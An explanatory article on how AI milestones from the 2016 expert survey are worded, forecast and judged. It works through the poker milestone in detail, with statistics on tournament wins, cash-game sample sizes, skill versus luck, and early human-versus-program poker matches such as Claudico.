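# AI milestone lists and how to judge whether a milestone has been met: the World Series of Poker and other cases

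## What an AI milestone is, and the 2016 list of 32 tasks

An AI milestone is a described task for which people forecast when an AI system will first succeed and later judge whether one has. Beating the world chess champion was one until 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue did it. Later lists include poker, strategy games, school essays, pop songs, mathematical theorems and folding laundry. Researchers who study the pace of AI progress ask experts for dates or probabilities for such tasks, then check some years later what AI systems have done. Forecasters use the word "resolution" for both the decision on whether an AI system has met the milestone and the rule for making that decision.

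Small differences in the rule for judging a milestone can change whether it counts as met. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, forecast with 60% confidence that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data) would bring progress in the strategy game StarCraft. His measure was a top-three finish in an annual tournament for StarCraft programs. A program that used deep learning came fourth. Brundage marked his forecast "barely false", but conceded that it had come true on a looser but still plausible reading, since deep learning had done well on parts of the game.

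Most people who ask about the future of AI want to know when machines will match humans at everything, but answers to that question are hard to interpret and can't be checked for decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked machine learning researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a condition it called high-level machine intelligence. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years. A different group was asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the equivalent figure was 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job, yet the two forecasts are 77 years apart.

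A forecast about a narrow task such as folding laundry can be checked within five or ten years. Grace and colleagues gave this as a reason for optimism about expert forecasts, because their respondents expected many of the milestones within a decade and the results would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". It is uncertain how far a good record on milestones carries over to forecasts of human-level AI. In a later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant correlation between a respondent's dates for milestones and the same person's date for human-level AI.

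### How the list came about

The best-known list comes from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran it with three academic colleagues. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning, and 352 of them (21%) answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The questionnaire was meant to take about twelve minutes, so the team showed each respondent only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Each forecast therefore comes from a small number of people, such as 24 for StarCraft, 37 for poker, and 52 for a task about working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

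The team developed its questions by interviewing machine learning researchers and asking the public. In March 2016 Grace (2016) posted a call for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do, with thirteen draft tasks and five aims. She wanted tasks from across the subfields of AI, ranging from nearly achievable to really hard. She wanted them close to existing, fairly narrow projects, such as a five-kilometre race for two-legged robots rather than an interpretive dance-off, because experts find those easier to think about. She also wanted tasks to relate to specific hard technical problems, such as one-shot learning (recognising a kind of object after seeing a single example), and to large changes in the world, such as the replacement of human drivers.

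These aims are sensible for choosing what to ask, but none of them covers how to judge later whether a machine has done the task.

The drafts changed before the survey went out. A transcription task moved from a quiet room to a noisy one. "Publishable in mathematics journals" became publishable in top journals, and the machine had to produce the theorems as well as prove them. The Putnam competition, a harder contest for undergraduates in North America, replaced the International Mathematical Olympiad. The StarCraft draft had "a human-like limit on moves per second", but the final version had none, so a program could in principle win through speed of command alone. Poker was not among the thirteen drafts and must have joined the list in the following weeks.

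One reader who replied to the call suggested asking when a single system could do several of the tasks, since combining abilities might take much longer than achieving each separately. The team asked only about each task on its own, so 32 unrelated programs could meet the 32 milestones.

AI Impacts published the finished list that December as *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), which describes the tasks as "relatively well specified" but gives no criteria for that. The closest thing to criteria comes from the later survey, for which Zhang and colleagues added four milestones in 2019. They looked for tasks with clear resolution criteria, which respondents would easily understand, on which AI researchers could claim some expertise, and whose resolution would reveal something important about AI progress. They had also wanted milestones to be high-impact, easy to understand and plausibly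 resolvable in the real world, but acknowledged that they could not have all three at once. Important tasks described in simple terms usually leave many details unspecified.

### Poker beside StarCraft and a school essay

Judging the poker item requires knowing a few terms. A hand is one deal of the cards. The players receive their cards and bet over several rounds, and one or more of them win the pot, which is everything bet on that deal. In no-limit hold'em, the form of poker played in the Main Event of the World Series of Poker, a player may bet all their chips at any time. Two players must place bets before each hand, and the larger bet is called the big blind. Stakes differ from table to table, so players measure winnings in big blinds.

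In a cash game, chips are money. Players who lose their chips can buy more, and they can leave with whatever chips they have. In a tournament, players pay a fee for a starting stack, drop out when they run out of chips, and win prizes based on finishing order. A player's win rate is their average winnings per hand, which players usually give in big blinds per 100 hands. Researchers often prefer thousandths of a big blind per hand, and ten of these equal one big blind per 100 hands. In a game with a $2 big blind, someone who wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands makes $10 every 100 hands on average.

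AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, which reproduces the questionnaire, gives only one sentence for the poker milestone: "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The StarCraft II milestone was more detailed. The program had to win "at least 50% of the time" against the best human players while working from a video of the screen, and the description briefly listed features of the game (continuous play, a huge range of actions, enemies partly out of sight, long-term plans). A looser task was to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades" and that plagiarism detectors would not flag, with a question about the whaling industry and the industrial revolution as an example.

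| | Poker | StarCraft II | History essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents or judges | Entrants in the World Series; which of its events is open | "The best" players; how many of them is open | A teacher; which school and which grade are open |
| Sample size | Open | A win rate of 50%; number of games open | Open: one essay, or most essays |
| Interface | Open | Video of the screen; speed of commands open | Open, including access to the internet |
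| Cost | Open | Open | Open |
| Generality | Open: one form of poker or several | Open: which maps, which of the three playable races | One school subject; range of questions open |

The StarCraft milestone is clearly the most precisely defined of the three, but it has a 50% win threshold and no set number of games. A resolver who accepts a short match will therefore fairly often accept a program that is not good enough. For example, a program whose true win rate against the best players is 40% fails the milestone, but it will win five or more games out of ten about 37% of the time. It will win fifty or more out of a hundred only about 3% of the time.

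The poker milestone has no threshold. "Well enough to win" could mean well enough to have a real chance of winning, in which case a large share of the human entrants already qualify. It could also mean well enough to be the favourite against the whole field, which probably no human is. Respondents presumably had something in between in mind, such as playing at the level of the top professionals, but each had to choose a standard alone. The interface is also unspecified. A program that receives the cards and bets as data has an easier task than a machine that has to sit at a table and watch people's faces.

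The essay task has a different weakness. "Would receive" is hypothetical, so nobody has to submit the essay to a teacher, and people differ on what counts as a high grade. A resolver has to imagine a typical class and marker, or run a small experiment that the wording does not describe.

Other tasks on the same list close some of these gaps in a single sentence. The Go task limits the machine to as many training games as the best human players have played. The Atari video game task forbids game-specific knowledge, which rules out a separate hand-built program for each game. The LEGO task calls for "non-specialized robotics hardware", and the laundry task requires the machine to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". No task on the list limits running costs, which is a little odd because the same questionnaire's definition of high-level machine intelligence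 includes the words "more cheaply".

### "Feasible" and "achieved and made public"

Respondents in 2016 forecast when each task would become feasible, not when a machine would first do it. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than a ..." if it chose to. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any lab would make that choice.

There is a good case for separating whether a task can be done from whether anyone wants to do it, as the definition does. A machine learning researcher may have an informed view on whether a two-legged robot could outrun the fastest humans through a city, but knows little more than anyone else about whether a company will pay for the attempt, which depends on budgets and publicity.

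However, it makes a "yes" easier to establish than a "no". If a lab does the task publicly, the task was feasible, and had been for some months, because the lab was less than a year from finishing throughout the last twelve months of the project. If no lab has done it, that tells us little about whether it was feasible. Patrick Levermore (2023), who later scored the 2016 forecasts, pointed out that a task that "has happened" must be feasible, but a feasible task need not have happened, and that a lab may also succeed in private. Good evidence for a "no" would be a rich lab trying hard for a year and failing, but labs seldom spend a year on a task from somebody else's list.

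One milestone was to play new levels of Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, better than the best humans. The 2016 respondents rated this the easiest of the 32 tasks, and in one version of the question their median answer was a 90% chance within six years. By 2022 no program had done it. Zhang and colleagues thought it might still be feasible, because academic labs with modest computing power had won the annual competition in most years and no large company had put effort into it. The competition's organisers suspected that the task was out of reach because deep learning was poorly suited to it. Either explanation could account for the lack of a successful program. The 2016 forecast may have been good if the task was feasible but had received little effort, but it was bad if the organisers were right.

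For their own survey, in the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the question to ask when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which would make it easier to determine objectively whether a forecast had resolved. They also reworded several tasks to replace judgements of quality with things a person can observe. A song "good enough to reach" the US Top 40 became a song that "reaches" it, and they made the same change to the task about a bestselling novel. The 2016 survey had required a machine to explain its moves in a game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", whereas the 2019 version required the explanation to help a novice play better. Their analysis of the new forecasts uses responses from 296 researchers, each of whom saw three milestones.

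With the new wording, forecasts again depend on researchers' interest in a task, because a forecast of achievement combines a guess about when the task will be feasible with a guess about how long it will then take someone to take it up and publish the result. Zhang and colleagues used this when they compared the two surveys. No lab can achieve a task before it is feasible, so if the 2019 date for achievement is earlier than the 2016 date for feasibility, researchers must have become more optimistic. If it is later, they may just have allowed for the delay. The 2019 date was earlier for 13 of the 18 shared milestones, by 24.7 years for the bestselling novel and 29.3 years for the Putnam competition.

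That argument is sound as long as the task stayed the same or became harder. Often it did, as when the high-school essay became a ten-page essay for a college class. But the LEGO task, which Zhang and colleagues mention among the tasks on which researchers had grown more optimistic, became easier. The 2016 version called for non-specialized hardware, while the 2019 version allowed specialized hardware, so an earlier date need not reflect any change of mind about robots.

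Zhang and colleagues left poker off the 2019 list because they considered it done. They counted a victory over top human players by Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, although it had not played in the World Series of Poker. Its makers published the result in July 2019.

### The poker forecasts, and how the question changed them

The 2016 team randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of its questions about dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The published paper has 25 as the middle figure, but the questionnaire has 20.) Either way, respondents supplied three points on a curve showing how the probability of feasibility rises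 with time. Someone with settled and consistent beliefs would give points on the same curve in both versions.

For poker, these are the median answers that AI Impacts published:

| Fixed probabilities | Years until feasible | Fixed years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Within 10 years | 70% |
| 50% | 3 | Within 20 years | 90% |
| 90% | 5.5 | Within 50 years | 99% |

Researchers asked how many years it would take for the poker milestone to have a 90% chance of being met answered five and a half. Those asked for the probability after a given number of years answered 70% for ten years and 90% only for twenty. This is the framing effect, in which two logically equivalent questions draw different forecasts from similar people. Only 37 people answered about poker, so if they were split evenly between the two versions, fewer than twenty answered each, and the exact figures are not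 very reliable.

The same thing happened across much of the list, though. Grace (2017), in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, counted the tasks that the median respondent thought more likely than not within ten years. The count was 28 out of 32 in the fixed-probabilities version and 16 in the fixed-years version. The 16 is generous because it includes nine tasks with a median of exactly 50%. The effect was still there when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the exercise in 2023. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in one version and 34 in the other.

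AI Impacts wrote that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they have to name probabilities, but Levermore disagreed after checking a sample of ten tasks. A fuller check using the published medians partly supports Levermore. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance, so the fixed-years group should have said 50% for ten years. It gave less than 50% on seven of these tasks, exactly 50% on five, and more than 50% on three (transcribing speech, LEGO and the imitation Taylor Swift song). But for the 13 tasks that the fixed-probabilities group expected sooner, including poker, the fixed-years group was more cautious on all but Angry Birds, where the two were about level.

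The effect is strongest for tasks that researchers thought were close. The choice of years may partly explain this. A respondent who thinks poker is three years away can't say so when the shortest period offered is ten years, and may take the periods as a hint about how far off the tasks are. This explanation is a guess. Zhang and colleagues listed the cause of the effect, and which version produces better forecasts, among the questions for future research.

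Grace and colleagues did not know which version to trust, so they averaged over both. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve defined by its shape and scale, to each respondent's three points. They then took the mean of all the curves at each year and found the year when it crossed 50%. For poker, this was after 3.6 years, around the start of 2020.

The forecast also depends on how researchers combine the answers. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers, they fitted the same kind of curve to each respondent's answers, but then drew a single curve using the median shape and median scale. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to outliers and some evidence suggests it gives more accurate forecasts. With this method, the poker milestone reached a 50% chance of being met in the middle of 2021, about a year and a half later than before.

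## Winning the World Series of Poker: what one tournament shows

The World Series of Poker is a series of about a hundred tournaments held in Las Vegas every summer. The events differ in the form of poker, the entry fee and the size of the field. Shillibier reported in *2026 WSOP Day 49* (2026) that in mid-July 2026 one event ended with a winner from a field of 11,185, while another, with a $25,000 entry fee, had 109 players on its first day. Card Player, a poker magazine, listed another 30 online events. The winner of each event receives a gold bracelet and can truthfully claim to have won at the World Series.

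Most people who talk about winning the World Series of Poker mean the Main Event, a no-limit hold'em tournament with a $10,000 entry fee. The 2016 milestone presumably refers to it too, although the wording would also allow a win against 109 other players in an event that mixes five games.

The Main Event drew a record 10,112 players in 2024, according to Newsday's *Jonathan Tamayo wins the World Series of Poker, earns $10 million*. PokerNews' *Lucas Jumalon Goes Wire-to-Wire at Final Table for 2026 WSOP Main Event* (2026) reports 9,208 entries in 2026, a prize pool of $85.6 million and a first prize of $10 million. The pool comes to $9,300 per entry, so the organisers kept 7% of the fees and the average player lost 7% of their fee. In 2025, only 1,461 of the 9,735 players (15%) won a prize, and the smallest prize was $15,000, according to Altoona Mirror's *Mizrachi wins $10M World Series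 of Poker title* (2025).

All players start with the same number of chips, which was about 60,000 in 2026, judging by the chip counts of the last nine players in Thomas (2026), *Supercomputer Predicts 2026 WSOP Main Winner After 1 Million Simulations*. The forced bets rise at intervals, so nobody can wait indefinitely for good cards. By the last hand the big blind was 4 million chips, and the two remaining players had fewer than 140 big blinds between them. Play took eleven days spread over five weeks, with a break for television. The schedule in Card Player's *ESPN To Broadcast World Series of Poker Main Event Live In August* had the last nine players stop on 13 July and return on 3 August.

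### Why a program can't enter

In the year of the survey, the World Series of Poker (2016) limited entry to "persons 21 years of age and older", which rules out a program playing in its own name. A person could still have played by following a program's advice, but the rules now forbid that too. Scott Burnham, a law professor, quotes the current rule in Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?* The rule bars players and spectators in the tournament room from using "charts, apps, artificial intelligence or any other form of electronic assistance" that could give one player an edge over another. The organisers tightened these rules for 2025 after an argument about electronic help and coaching at the previous year's final table, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year's Main Event controversy*.

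The ban may be hard to enforce. Players are allowed to carry phones until the last three tables, and Burnham asked in *Contracts And Poker* how officials are supposed to know what a player is looking at. So a program could conceivably help somebody win the Main Event without anyone else finding out.

The ban makes the choice between "feasible" and "achieved and made public" matter a great deal for poker. The tournament's entry rules don't affect whether a lab could build a good enough program. But read literally, the 2019 wording would have left the milestone unmet for as long as the organisers kept programs out, however well the programs played. Under either wording, the judge has to rely on evidence from outside the tournament.

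### The arithmetic of one win

Suppose the organisers did let a program in, and it won. The result would make headlines, but it would be weak evidence of skill.

In a field of 10,000 with one winner, the average player's chance of winning is 1 in 10,000. A program ten times as likely to win would win one Main Event in 1,000 on average. If it entered every year for ten years, its chance of winning at least once would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. It would need 693 years to have an even chance of a win, and the 2025 World Series was the 56th.

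Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much to conclude from a win. Start with the odds that the program is ten times better than average, as against merely average. Multiply them by the ratio of the two chances of winning:

(1 / 1,000) ÷ (1 / 10,000) = 10

Someone who gave the program a 1% chance of being that good (odds of 1 to 99) should move to about 9% (odds of 10 to 99) after a win. Someone who started at 50% should move to 91%. A win should therefore convince only people who already thought the program had about an even chance of being that good.

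A loss barely changes the odds that the player is the better one rather than the average one. The average player loses with probability 0.9999 and the better one with probability 0.999, so one loss lowers the odds by less than 0.1%. Ten losses in a row would lower them by about 1%.

The factor of 10 also depends on knowing that only one program entered. Ten average programs together have the same 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a winner as one program that is ten times better than average. If a lab announces a win without saying how many programs it entered, the win is equally likely under both explanations and shouldn't change the odds between them.

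Knowing the number of entries only partly solves the problem if the number is large. Suppose a lab fills 1,000 of the 10,000 seats with copies of one program. If the program is average, one of the copies wins 10% of the time. If it is ten times better, one of them wins about 53% of the time, which is less than ten times as often because the copies also compete with one another. A win therefore multiplies the odds that the program is ten times better, rather than average, by only about five. The World Series of Poker's rules (2009) allowed one entry per person per event, but a lab with a thousand willing employees could get round a rule like that.

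Entrants who share a backer also have reasons to help one another. In a $1,500 event at the 2025 World Series, one of the last two players stood to collect a $1 million bonus from an outside promotion if he won, and he came back from well behind to win. *2026 WSOP Looks to Head Off Potential Problems Repeating from 2025* (Burton, 2026) describes allegations that his opponent lost chips to him on purpose. The organisers left the title vacant and split the top two prizes between the players. Copies of a program wouldn't need an agreement, since their designer could build the cooperation in.

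### How many hands a cash game needs

A cash game is a much better test than a single tournament. The blinds stay the same and nobody is knocked out, so each hand is a new trial and the results can be averaged. The number of hands needed depends on the size of the player's edge and how much luck affects the results.

Divide the play into blocks of 100 hands. Call the player's true edge *e*, in big blinds per block, and the standard deviation of the result of one block *s* (roughly, how far a typical block lands from the player's average). After *n* blocks, the standard error of the measured win rate, meaning its typical distance from the true one, is *s*/√*n*. The usual demand is that the edge should be at least two standard errors, because a player with no edge would score that high only about 2% of the time. Setting *e* = 2*s*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

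*n* = (2*s* / *e*)²

With a standard deviation of 100 and an edge of 5, this is (2 × 100 / 5)² = 1,600 blocks, or 160,000 hands.

We can check both of those inputs against real play. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance*, analysed a year of no-limit hold'em cash games from a large poker website. Players in the top tenth over the first six months won 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands over the next six, before the site's commission. So 5 is a reasonable figure for a good player against ordinary opponents.

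Their paper also allows an estimate of the standard deviation. In one simulation they drew hands at random from the records of very strong and very weak players and compared the totals. The strong players were better by 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands on average, yet after 1,000 hands they were still behind 29% of the time. If the results follow a bell curve and both groups vary equally, a single player's standard deviation must be about 86 big blinds per 100 hands. The figures for 100 hands (behind 43% of the time) and 10,000 hands (4%) lead to almost the same number. A standard deviation of 100 is thus a round figure on the high side, and the choice matters less than the size of the edge:

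| True edge, big blinds per 100 hands | Hands needed if the standard deviation is 100 | Hands needed if it is 86 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10,000 | 7,400 |
| 10 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 118,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 740,000 |

Halving a program's edge quadruples the number of hands needed to detect it. The edge is likely to be smaller against better opponents, so testing against them will probably take more hands.

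Even these numbers are a little optimistic, because a player whose true edge is exactly 5 will score below 5, and so miss the two-standard-error mark, in half of all 160,000-hand samples. To pass the test four times out of five, the player needs about 320,000 hands. Researchers can shorten matches considerably with variance reduction, which removes part of the luck from the results without favouring either side.

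The winner of the Main Event plays far fewer than 160,000 hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues put online play at 60 to 80 hands an hour at one table, and note that live play is slower. Even at 80 hands an hour, which is surely too high, eleven twelve-hour days would come to 10,560 hands, about a fifteenth of 160,000. Results from tournament hands are also harder to add up, because a big blind is a small part of a player's chips on the first day and may be a large part on the last.

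### Skill and luck among human players

None of this means that poker is a game of chance. Good players do win more, but over a short stretch luck hides it.

A University of Bremen experiment was much too short to find the difference between expert and average poker players. According to Neuroskeptic's *Is Poker A Game of Skill or Luck?* (2012), the researchers recruited 300 players, classed half as experts, and sat them at tables of three experts and three average players for 60 hands. Half of the 300 played no-limit. The researchers also fixed the deal so that some seats got better cards than others. The experts did not finish with more money, according to the abstract, as reproduced on the blog Preposterous Universe. The 75 no-limit experts played 4,500 hands between them, and with an ordinary deal the standard error on their combined win rate would be about 15 big blinds per 100 hands.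 Controlling the cards should have reduced that somewhat, but the experiment could still easily have missed an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, so the result is poor evidence that skill doesn't matter.

Potter van Loon and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand, covering about 611,000 players at three levels of stakes. Among players with at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, they checked whether those who did well also did well in the next six. To avoid rewarding a short run of luck, they ranked players by their average winnings divided by the standard error of that average. Of the players in the top tenth, 20.7% stayed there, compared with the 10% that would have stayed if poker were pure chance, and only 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth.

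That is clear evidence of skill, but skill is hard to spot in an individual. Nearly four out of five players in the top tenth had dropped out of it half a year later. Past results, playing style and experience together explained only 3.3% of the variation in players' later win rates. The researchers also pooled players of similar rank into a hundred groups, which averaged about 2.1 million hands in the first period and 1.0 million in the second. Past win rates explained 67% of the variation in the groups' later win rates. Pooling averages out luck, much as playing a million hands would for one person.

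The same paper is the source of the often repeated finding that skill outweighs luck after about 1,500 hands. This figure is far lower than 160,000 because it measures something different. Potter van Loon and colleagues compared the best 1% of players with the worst 1%, a gap of 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands. They also counted skill as dominant once the better group was ahead 75% of the time, reasoning that skill then decides half of the comparisons and coin flips decide the rest. When they compared the best and worst tenths of players, the figure rose to about 6,500 hands. For a judge, 75% is too low a standard because the test would pick the wrong player one time in four.

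A tournament produces only one finishing place per player, while online cash games produce millions of hands. *Poker Superstars* (Croson, Fishman and Pope, 2008) examined players who finished in the top 18 in 81 high-stakes tournaments. Those who had done so before tended to finish higher within the 18 than those who hadn't, and the differences in skill were about as large as among professional golfers in a similar analysis.

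The appealing comparison with golf rested on thin data. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, pointed out that more than two thirds of the players appeared only once, so those players' results couldn't show whether anyone repeats a success. Looking only at high finishers also favors players who take big risks. They usually go out early but have a lot of chips when the risks pay off, so among the last 18 they look better than cautious players of equal ability.

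Levitt and Miles avoided both problems because the organisers of the 2010 World Series released the full list of entrants for all 57 tournaments. Before looking at any results, they marked 720 of the 32,496 players as highly skilled, using magazine and website rankings, earlier winnings and past titles. These players earned a return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. In pairings of a skilled player with another entrant, where at least one of them had won a prize, the skilled player finished higher 54.9% of the time. Levitt and Miles compared this with Major League Baseball, where teams that reached the previous year's playoffs win 55.7% of their games against teams that didn't.

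The gap in returns looks less certain than they claimed when they called it highly significant. Their published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 22 percentage points on the skilled group's return, so the 46-point gap is only about two standard errors. Most of the uncertainty comes from a few huge prizes. Without the Main Event, the returns were 9.8% and −13.8%, and the gap is just under two standard errors. Even this much evidence required 8,850 entries by players with established reputations. Their finding that the skilled players won a prize 12% more often than average is stronger, at nearly four standard errors by a similar calculation, because it doesn't depend on who won the largest prizes.

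Subtracting one set of totals from the other gives the results for the Main Event alone. The skilled players got back $2.40 for every dollar they paid to enter, and the others got 82 cents, a ratio of about three to one. If chances of winning differ by the same ratio, a victory triples the odds that a player belongs to the skilled group, well below the factor of ten assumed earlier. Even that ratio is uncertain, because the skilled players' prizes came to $13.6 million in a tournament that paid its winner nearly $9 million, so two or three high finishes could account for most of the money.

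The study's most useful result for judging the poker milestone is that previous winners of World Series events lost money as a group in 2010. Levitt and Miles counted 311 of them among that year's entrants. These players lost 14.3% of their entry fees, almost as much as players with no sign of skill. The standard error is about 13 percentage points, so their true expected return may have been slightly above break-even. Some had presumably won long before and not kept up as the game changed. But of the study's six markers of skill, a past title was the only one whose holders lost money overall.

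### Two readings of "well enough to win"

If "well enough to win" only means having a real chance, the standard is low. Chris Moneymaker, an accountant, won the Main Event in 2003. PokerNews described the last two players in 2026 as "relatively inexperienced", and neither had previously won as much as $100,000 in one tournament. The winner, Lucas Jumalon, was a 22-year-old recent university graduate. Only three of the last nine players had more than $500,000 in earlier live tournament winnings, according to Card Player (2026). With thousands of inexperienced players in the field, some are bound to reach the end.

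A program would meet this standard if it played about as well as an ordinary entrant, who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. Researchers could test this by having it play against a cross-section of entrants and checking whether it at least breaks even. By the formula above, 40,000 hands are enough to tell a program that breaks even from one that loses 10 big blinds per 100 hands.

Cash games don't test everything a tournament does. As the field shrinks, tournament players must decide when survival is worth more than chips, because the next elimination may raise everyone else's prize by a million dollars. A large stack also gives a player an extra advantage. Thomas reported that a poker training company simulated the 2026 final table a million times before it was played, and Jumalon, who held 35% of the chips, won 40% of the simulations. The company's founder explained that the other players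 had too much prize money at risk to fight back as freely. But Potter van Loon and colleagues doubted that tournaments and cash games differ much in how much skill they require, and found that players with good tournament records also tended to do better in cash games. A cash game is therefore a fair substitute for the first days of the Main Event, but less so for the last days.

Testing a program directly in tournaments would take a very long time. A player who wins prizes 12% more often than average, like the skilled group in 2010, would have to enter about 1,600 Main Events before the difference reached two standard errors. Simulated tournaments are quick, but their results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated opponents play like real entrants. The training company's favourite won in 2026, but one correct pick is weak evidence that its simulator is accurate, just as one title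 is weak evidence of a player's skill.

If "well enough to win" means playing better than the best humans, the program has to face stronger opponents over more hands. Somebody has to decide who the best players are, and reputation is an inconsistent guide. In the 2010 data, the players on one magazine's list of the top 250 made a return of 36%, while those on another magazine's list made 9%. The program then has to beat the chosen opponents in a cash game by at least two standard errors. Its edge against top professionals may well be 2 big blinds per 100 hands or less, so without variance reduction the test would take a million hands or more.

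A program could pass that test and still not be the most likely winner of the Main Event. Weaker players start with most of the chips, so the favourite is whoever takes the most from them. A program that is very hard to beat but makes no special effort to punish mistakes might beat every professional at the table and still win less from amateurs than the professionals do. To find out, a judge would have to compare the win rates of the program and the professionals against the same mix of opponents. Luck affects both win rates, which doubles the number of hands needed. Detecting a difference of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would take 320,000 hands from the program and another 320,000 from the professionals.

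## Two-player poker matches: Claudico, DeepStack and Libratus

Researchers who wanted to compare poker programs with people organised their own matches, in which they chose the opponents, set the number of hands, and gave both sides the same number of chips at the start of every hand. The best-known early matches had two players. In *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) preferred this form of the game because a single opponent has nobody to collude with and there is no weak player at the table to make a mediocre one look good. However, people in the Main Event play most of their hands at a full table, so a two-player match tests only part of what the tournament demands.

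### Polaris and Cepheus

Good players "crushed, absolutely smashed" the University of Alberta's early poker programs, one of the researchers recalls in Amii's *How AI Changed Poker* (2021). The group first did better at limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size. Its program Polaris played four matches against professionals in 2007, winning one, tying one and losing two. A stronger version won three matches, lost two and tied one in 2008, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015).

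In 2008, Polaris won by only 195 big blinds over about 6,000 hands, or 3.25 per 100 hands. Luck matters less in limit poker than in no-limit, but even if the standard deviation were 50 big blinds per 100 hands, half the round figure used earlier for no-limit, the standard error would be about 6.5, twice Polaris's winning margin. The organisers' precautions against card luck would have reduced the standard error somewhat.

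In January 2015 the same group announced a result that did not depend on a match. Every two-player game where one side wins what the other loses has a pair of strategies, called a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes turns in each seat can't lose on average against any opponent. The group's program Cepheus came very close to an equilibrium strategy for limit hold'em. The best possible opponent would win only about 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands against it (0.000986 per hand).

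That figure is the strategy's exploitability. With the same standard deviation of 50, an opponent who knew the perfect counter-strategy would need about 100 million hands to show an edge of two standard errors. At 80 hands an hour for twelve hours a day, that would take about 290 years. A judge who has this bound doesn't have to choose opponents or worry about luck, because it covers every opponent.

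Limit hold'em has just under 10¹⁴ decision points and two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a strategy in a game as large as no-limit, so researchers went back to testing their programs against people.

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm built Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University. It played at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015 against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em. Two months earlier, Polk had published a ranking of such players with himself first, Kim second and Li third. Ganzfried considers these rankings largely subjective, although they take account of who has beaten whom and who refuses to play whom.

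Claudico's four opponents each played 20,000 hands against it. Over the 80,000 hands, Claudico lost 732,713 chips. The big blind was 100 chips, so its opponents won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

The organisers used duplicate deals to reduce the luck of the cards. They paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and put partners in different rooms. When Polk held a pair of aces against Claudico's pair of kings, Claudico held the aces against Les, who had the kings. Suppose Polk wins $5,000 from the program with the aces, while Les loses $10,000 to it with the kings. Polk's hand alone suggests that he played well. Over both hands, each side has had the better cards once and the program is $5,000 ahead.

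Duplicate deals cancel out the luck of the cards only in a pair's combined result, since one partner may still get better cards than the other. They also don't remove luck in the betting, such as when a player happens to bluff against a strong hand.

Carnegie Mellon and the casino described the outcome as a statistical tie, although the professionals won more chips overall and three of the four finished ahead individually. Spice and Watts (2015) wrote in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* that the professionals' lead was "not quite large enough to attain statistical significance". Sandholm told Card Player that "even pulling off a statistical tie with them is a tremendous achievement". *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that Polk smiled and shook his head when Sandholm insisted during the last hands that the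 match was a draw.

Although Ganzfried had helped build the program, he called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans". He reported that it was significant at the 90% level but not the 95% level. On the usual two-sided test, this means the humans' margin of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands was between 1.64 and 1.96 standard errors, so one standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard deviation was therefore around 140 big blinds per 100 hands, well above the round figure of 100 used for ordinary cash games. Both sides began each hand with 200 big blinds, which allows very large pots.

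With a standard error of 5, the 95% range for the professionals' true edge runs from about −0.6 to 19. The range includes zero, as the university said, but "tie" was a poor word for the result because an edge of 18 fits the data as well as an edge of zero. Someone who started with no opinion about which side was better should have ended up about 97% confident that the professionals were better.

Poker players do not usually ask for this much evidence. Ganzfried mentions that Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands in a 15,000-hand challenge. If the standard deviation is 140 big blinds per 100 hands, the standard error is about 11, so that result would also count as a tie by the university's reasoning.

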